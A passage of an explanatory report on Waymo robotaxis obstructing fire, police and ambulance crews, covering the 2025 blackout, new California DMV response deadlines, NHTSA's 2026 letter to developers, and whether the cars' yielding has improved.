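Waymo told the CPUC that a sudden rise in requests from its cars about dead traffic lights now sets off an internal alert, so that staff can act sooner. It said it can now also mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests they send. At the March hearing, Waymo said it had given hotline staff more training and set up a triage system to handle the most urgent problems first. It agreed with the city that it had come to rely too much on first responders to remove its cars.

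The region marking addresses the cause of the backlog and should help in the next blackout. It is less clear what would happen if a different kind of emergency stopped the cars. The hotline had already failed once without a citywide power cut, on June 8, 2025, when dispatchers made five calls totaling 38 minutes and got no effective response until the mayor sent a text message. At the hearing, Waymo declined to disclose how many cars it had for each remote agent, or when it would add enough capacity to answer faster. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether the hotline would work better next time.

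The city asked the state to require companies to have emergency plans that grow with their fleets, and to test those plans in exercises with local agencies. In reply to the CPUC's questions, Waymo said the December outage had raised no safety issue that needed new rules. In May 2026, CPUC staff considering Waymo's latest expansion asked how the company would protect riders during major disruptions. They found the answer satisfactory and approved the expansion in August (CPUC, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). San Diego's transit agency had cited the outage in a protest, but staff ruled that its objections were outside the scope of the procedure.

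After the July 4 gridlock in San Francisco, Mayor Lurie asked California's transportation secretary for statewide standards covering major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

### Deadlines and a possible fee

The California DMV had already adopted stricter rules on April 28, 2026, partly to carry out AB 1777, a 2024 state law. The DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* contains the main requirements for stuck cars, which took effect on July 1. A company must certify that it has a hotline for emergency officials and that staff who know the car's situation answer within 30 seconds. An official near the car must be able to reach those staff just as quickly through the car's voice link. The staff must be able to immobilize the car, let the official move it, or make it move as the official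 directs.

The rule requires companies to answer a call within 30 seconds but sets no deadline for moving the car, so a company could answer every call on time and still leave an ambulance waiting for a field team. The rule would still have helped in December, when dispatchers spent most of their calls on hold.

A second deadline covers avoidance areas. Within two minutes of receiving an electronic message from an emergency official, a company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says that any car already inside the area must exit, but the regulation only requires the company to issue the direction. The department changed an earlier draft after some commenters complained that it demanded more than AB 1777 did, as California DMV's *Final Statement of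 Reasons* explains. On Grant Avenue, Waymo might have met the requirement while its car stayed across the street.

The rules also address training, which the city raised in 2023. They set qualifications and training requirements for remote agents and require companies to teach firefighters and police how to use any manual override. Each company must publish a plan with instructions for first responders on getting its cars off the road, with or without a remote agent's help. A companion regulation from the California DMV requires the company to review the plan every year and update it based on actual incidents. If a company breaks the rules, the DMV can limit its fleet size, area or hours, or suspend its permit.

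On September 30, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1246, which sets further emergency-response requirements for driverless-car companies, according to SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). In Congress, Kevin Mullin introduced a bill in July for national standards to keep driverless cars from impeding emergency operations, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026).

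Supervisor Connie Chan has proposed a cost-recovery fee that would charge companies when their driverless cars obstruct emergency crews or cause false emergency reports. A company could owe the fee even if its staff had answered the phone within 30 seconds. In July 2026 the city attorney was still drafting the measure. Chan's office expected to bring it to the full Board of Supervisors within months and hoped it would take effect before the end of the year.

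## How Waymo's cars detect and yield to emergency crews, and what has changed

Crews need the hotline only when a Waymo fails to get out of the way. In most encounters, the car should detect the emergency vehicle, locate it and make room on its own. Waymo (2023) called these encounters "incredibly common" and said they happened hundreds of times a day, when it had about 250 active cars.

### From siren to stop

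Waymo was working on detecting emergency vehicles years before it charged for rides in San Francisco. In 2017 it held a test day with the police and fire departments of Chandler, Arizona, which it described in *Recognizing the sights and sounds of emergency vehicles* (2017). Police cars, motorcycles, ambulances, fire trucks and a few undercover vehicles followed, passed and led Waymo's minivans while the minivans' sensors recorded them at various speeds, distances and angles. Waymo used the recordings to train its software to recognize emergency vehicles it had not encountered before.

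Waymo's cars carry microphones to detect sirens, which people often hear before they see the emergency vehicle. The 2017 microphones could pick up sounds twice as far away as the previous set. Cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, detect the vehicle and its flashing lights.

The system then estimates how far away the vehicle is and in what direction. In a letter to SFCTA, Waymo (2024) said it also trains its prediction models on signals from emergency vehicles. These models forecast what other road users will do next.

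A Waymo car may pull over for a siren coming from behind and may yield at the intersection for one coming from ahead. Waymo says in its August 2024 guide for first responders that when a police or emergency vehicle flashes its lights behind a car, the car should pull over and stop once it finds a safe place. If police have pulled the car over, it should stay put until the stop ends. It can unlock its doors and lower its windows so that an officer can talk to a Waymo employee and confirm when it may leave.

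A Waymo car should avoid the scene of a fire or crash altogether. According to the Passenger Safety Plan in Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), the cars can detect an emergency scene from far enough away to maneuver clear of it, making a multi-point turn if necessary. CPUC staff approved the plan in August 2026.

### When stopping blocks the way

On a wide road, pulling over and stopping works well. On a narrow street with parked cars on both sides, there may be nowhere to pull over, and a car that stops in the lane blocks the fire engine it is yielding to. If they meet head-on, one of them has to back up. At a fire station, a car that stops when it detects a departing engine's lights may block the door. Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders*, their slides for the August 2023 hearing, that California law forbids stopping within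 15 feet of a fire station driveway.

Flashing lights can also mean either that a driver should stop and stay stopped, as when police pull over a speeder, or that drivers should clear the road, as when a fire engine is stuck in traffic. Confusion between the two might explain why, in June 2023, a Waymo stopped in front of a fire engine on Interstate 280 and moved only after the crew turned off the engine's lights.

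Cars also stop when their software can't determine what to do, as some did at dark traffic lights in December 2025 while they waited for a remote agent's answer. Help normally comes within seconds, according to the Passenger Safety Plan. A stopped car is less likely to hit anyone, but it delays whoever is stuck behind it.

The plan also describes an exception to the rule that remote agents only advise. In "very limited circumstances", Waymo's staff can move a car themselves, very slowly and over a very short distance. Waymo gives the example of moving one from a freeway lane onto the shoulder. Moving a car a few feet would sometimes be enough to free a fire engine too, but the plan does not mention that use.

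### What San Francisco asked for in 2023

At the August 2023 hearing, city officials asked for faster avoidance areas, better recognition of caution tape, cones and wires, prompt obedience to people directing traffic, and a better response to lights and sirens. They also wanted emergency crews to help design and evaluate the improvements at the companies' expense. Nicholson and colleagues noted that both companies cited errors by their remote agents when they reviewed a sample of incidents with the city.

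Waymo said at the same hearing that it had shown SFFD leaders software changes that should prevent similar incidents. Its later publications do not make clear what those changes were. In the November 2024 letter, Waymo wrote that its senior safety and engineering staff met regularly with fire and police leaders and that it had used their feedback to improve the cars "when needed", but it did not name or date any improvements.

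A month later, Waymo was slightly more specific, listing three features it had refined with help from emergency officials in San Francisco and Phoenix: advanced detection of emergency vehicles and sirens, real-time response to hand signals, and a secure way to release a car into manual mode. It gave no release dates. Its cars had been detecting sirens since at least 2017, and SFFD crews were already using manual mode in 2023, so the list does not show what changed after the city made its requests.

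After the December 2025 power outage, Waymo added an internal alert and a way to mark a blacked-out region. Both were in place by January 30, 2026, which makes them the changes that can be dated most closely. They deal with dark traffic lights, which were not one of the city's four requests. Waymo also updated its Passenger Safety Plan that month and listed the main revisions since March 2025. The list, which Waymo said was not exhaustive, included a new car model and a button that lets riders honk the horn, but no change in how the cars respond to sirens, cones or hand signals.

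### Avoidance areas

In 2023 the city suggested that companies could set up avoidance areas faster by using the alerts it already sent to the public. One alert, sent that July or August, told people to avoid Octavia and Oak streets because of a fire.

By January 2026 Waymo had arrangements with "select public safety agencies" to be told quickly which areas to avoid, according to its safety plan. If one of its cars came upon an unplanned road closure, the company could also quickly reroute the rest of the fleet. This is close to what the city had asked for, but Waymo did not name the agencies, say when the arrangements began or give a figure for how quickly its cars respond.

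The blocked unit near Grant Avenue during the December 2025 outage suggests that the system was not yet reliable. Since July 2026, the state has required the company to act on dispatchers' messages within two minutes, which should speed up its response.

Even a fast system would solve only part of the problem, because an avoidance area protects only the scene of an emergency, and many of the 2023 incidents happened on the way there or at the station door. Setting up an avoidance area also depends on a dispatcher having time to send the message.

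Permanent exclusion zones are easier to set up because nobody has to act in a hurry. Lieutenant William White of the Austin police told PERF, a police research organization, that his department had worked to keep driverless cars out of some areas, mainly around critical infrastructure. That approach suits places the police can identify in advance, but they can't predict where a house will catch fire.

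### Tape, cones and wires

Waymo's 2024 guide says the cars identify "temporary traffic control devices", a category that includes cones. It does not mention caution tape or fallen wires, the other two items on the city's list. In August 2023, Waymo reported "rapid ongoing improvements" around construction sites but did not describe them.

In late May 2026 Waymo suspended freeway service in the Bay Area and three other places while it reconsidered how its cars handle construction zones. SFist's *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (2026) reports that a rider in San Francisco had said a robotaxi drove through an active freeway work zone, which brought a police response. At both work zones and fire scenes, the car has to see the cones and recognize that the road beyond them is closed. The suspension suggests that nearly three years after the city's request, Waymo was not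 satisfied with how its cars did this, at least on freeways.

### People directing traffic

San Francisco officials wanted cars to obey hand signals because an officer directing traffic at an intersection can't safely walk away to talk to a remote agent about one car. They gave signal outages, storm damage, motorcades and special events as examples of when this matters.

The best evidence that Waymo's cars can follow directions still comes from TÜV SÜD's closed-course tests in 2024. Police in Austin have found the cars less dependable on real streets. White told PERF that his department's problems with Waymo included an "inconsistent response to traffic control". In one case, a Waymo stopped at an intersection where motorcycle officers were holding traffic for a motorcade, then drove around an officer and into the motorcade's lane. White made these remarks after Waymo had largely taken over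 the Austin market from Cruise, so they concern later software than 2023's. Officers still have to watch each car if the cars obey only some of the time.

In a traffic break, highway patrol cars drive in front of traffic to slow it down or hold it back. On November 10, 2026, ABC7 shared a video of a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco speeding past other traffic and coming dangerously close to a patrol car that was doing this. The Waymo then appeared to try to pass the patrol cars and at one point switched on its turn signal, according to *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026). The highway patrol had not commented. One video can't show whether the car failed to detect the patrol cars or detected them but misinterpreted what they were doing, or how often this happens.

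Since July 1, 2026, officers have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when a car breaks a traffic law or enters an active emergency scene, which may lead to better records. Maxwell reported that the company must send each notice to the California DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer asks for a priority review.

### Lights and sirens

Waymo's cars seem to have more trouble responding to emergency vehicles than detecting their sirens. In the nose-to-nose standoffs that Mariano Elias of the SFFD described to ABC7 San Francisco, the car had detected the engine, but its response didn't help. Waymo's safety plan includes a multi-point turn that could get a car out of this position, but Elias's account suggests that the cars don't always manage one when a crew needs it.

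Waymo said in 2024 that its cars successfully handled hundreds of interactions with emergency vehicles and scenes every day, but it did not say how many they handled badly. Waymo's claim and the fire department's complaints can both be true. The 2023 figures for Waymo and Cruise imply very roughly one SFFD report for every 600 encounters. At that rate, a fleet with hundreds of encounters a day would get in a crew's way about once every one to three days.

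A failure in Austin drew national attention. On March 1, 2026, a Waymo on its way to pick up a passenger stopped across the street and blocked an ambulance for about a minute. The ambulance was heading to a mass shooting downtown. Austin's emergency medical service said the incident had not affected the overall response, according to Axios' *Waymo will skip public meeting on ambulance-blocking robotaxi* (2026). Waymo declined to attend a public meeting about it, saying it had already answered officials' questions in private.

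### The March 2026 meeting

That same month, first responders from Austin and San Francisco met privately with NHTSA. WIRED described the meeting in April, and Jalopnik's *Waymo's Confusion Around Emergency Vehicles Is Only Getting Worse* repeated parts of its account. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management, told the regulator that the city was seeing "backsliding of some things that had been improved upon". According to Jalopnik, attendees also discussed cars that froze when people at a scene needed them to move, and officials said reaching someone at Waymo had taken up to three minutes.

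Carroll was well placed to notice a change because her department runs the city's 911 center. Her remark implies that Waymo's performance had improved before it got worse. But she gave no figures in the remarks Jalopnik quoted, and it is unclear which improvements had been lost. The December outage had happened only three months earlier, and a larger fleet could produce more incidents even if the software had not changed.

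Jalopnik reported that Waymo had told WIRED it was working with San Francisco officials on clearer lines of communication. Jalopnik also wrongly placed the Austin shooting in San Francisco, so it may have confused the two cities here too. In either city, better communication would help crews contact Waymo sooner but would not prevent its cars from freezing.

A CNN investigation published around the start of June reached a similar conclusion from other evidence, including government records, police reports and lawsuits. According to SFist, it found that driverless cars were creating new problems that cities, regulators and emergency responders were still struggling to address. SFist also noted Waymo's data showing that its cars are much less likely than human drivers to cause serious injuries, but that measure does not count blocked ambulances.

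### NHTSA's letter of July 8, 2026

Four months after the meeting, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to every developer of driverless systems. NHTSA (2026) had found "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other first responders over the previous several months. Some had driven into active emergency scenes or blocked ambulances and firefighters. Others had failed to recognize or respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones. Much of this list matches the one San Francisco had presented three years earlier.

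The letter named no company, but Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) confidently identified it as Waymo, which by then had driverless operations in 11 US cities. Morrison did not say how many incidents NHTSA had documented or where, so outsiders can't use the letter to judge whether the problem was growing faster than the fleet.

Morrison also wrote that emergency scenes are not rare or extreme. He expected the industry to call them "edge cases", the developers' term for situations so rare that the software has had little chance to learn them, and he rejected that defense. He wrote that a system that can't detect emergency scenes and respond properly has a "functional insufficiency", an engineering term for a design that falls short of its task even when nothing has broken. Waymo's own count of its encounters with emergency vehicles supports his argument,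 since it shows that they are an ordinary part of driving in a city.

Morrison asked the companies to focus their resources on the problem immediately and said NHTSA would schedule meetings with them by the end of July to hear their solutions. He set no standard for the cars to meet and no deadline for fixing them, but the letter warned that NHTSA would use its enforcement powers against developers that failed to address significant safety concerns. Morrison noted that human drivers who impede an emergency response can face fines or even jail, but Axios found it unclear what penalty a company would face. A week after the letter, NHTSA had not opened a safety investigation into the issue, and Waymo declined to comment.

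Neither NHTSA nor Waymo appears to have published an account of what the meetings produced. In *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, the announcement that accompanied the letter, NHTSA said it had begun developing national performance standards for driverless cars and drafting its first major safety guidance for their developers since 2017. It did not say whether either would cover emergency scenes.

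Kevin Mullin's bill in Congress, which ABC7 San Francisco identified as the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, targets the problem. Mayor Daniel Lurie joined Mullin on the steps of a fire station on July 28 to back the bill, according to *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026).

### Have the cars improved?

Lurie supported the bill although he had been friendly to Waymo. In 2025, he welcomed its cars onto Market Street, which is closed to private cars. Earlier in July 2026, he had credited the companies with improvements over the previous couple of years.

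He gave no figures, and the SFFD's counts from 2024 and 2026 do not settle the question. Carroll's remark about backsliding somewhat supports Lurie's view, since she too thought there had been improvements, but she thought some had not lasted.

In late November 2026, UC Berkeley researchers were still surveying firefighters, ambulance crews and police about responding to emergencies around driverless cars, according to FireRescue1's *Survey asks fire, EMS and police* (2026). The results could show whether crews elsewhere have the same complaints, but measuring how often a car fails to yield would require the companies' records of encounters with emergency vehicles.

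Maxwell reported that Waymo plans to expand from 4,000 cars to 20,000 in 14 months. If each car drives as much as before, Waymo would have to cut its rate of obstructing crews by 80 percent to keep the total number of incidents from rising.
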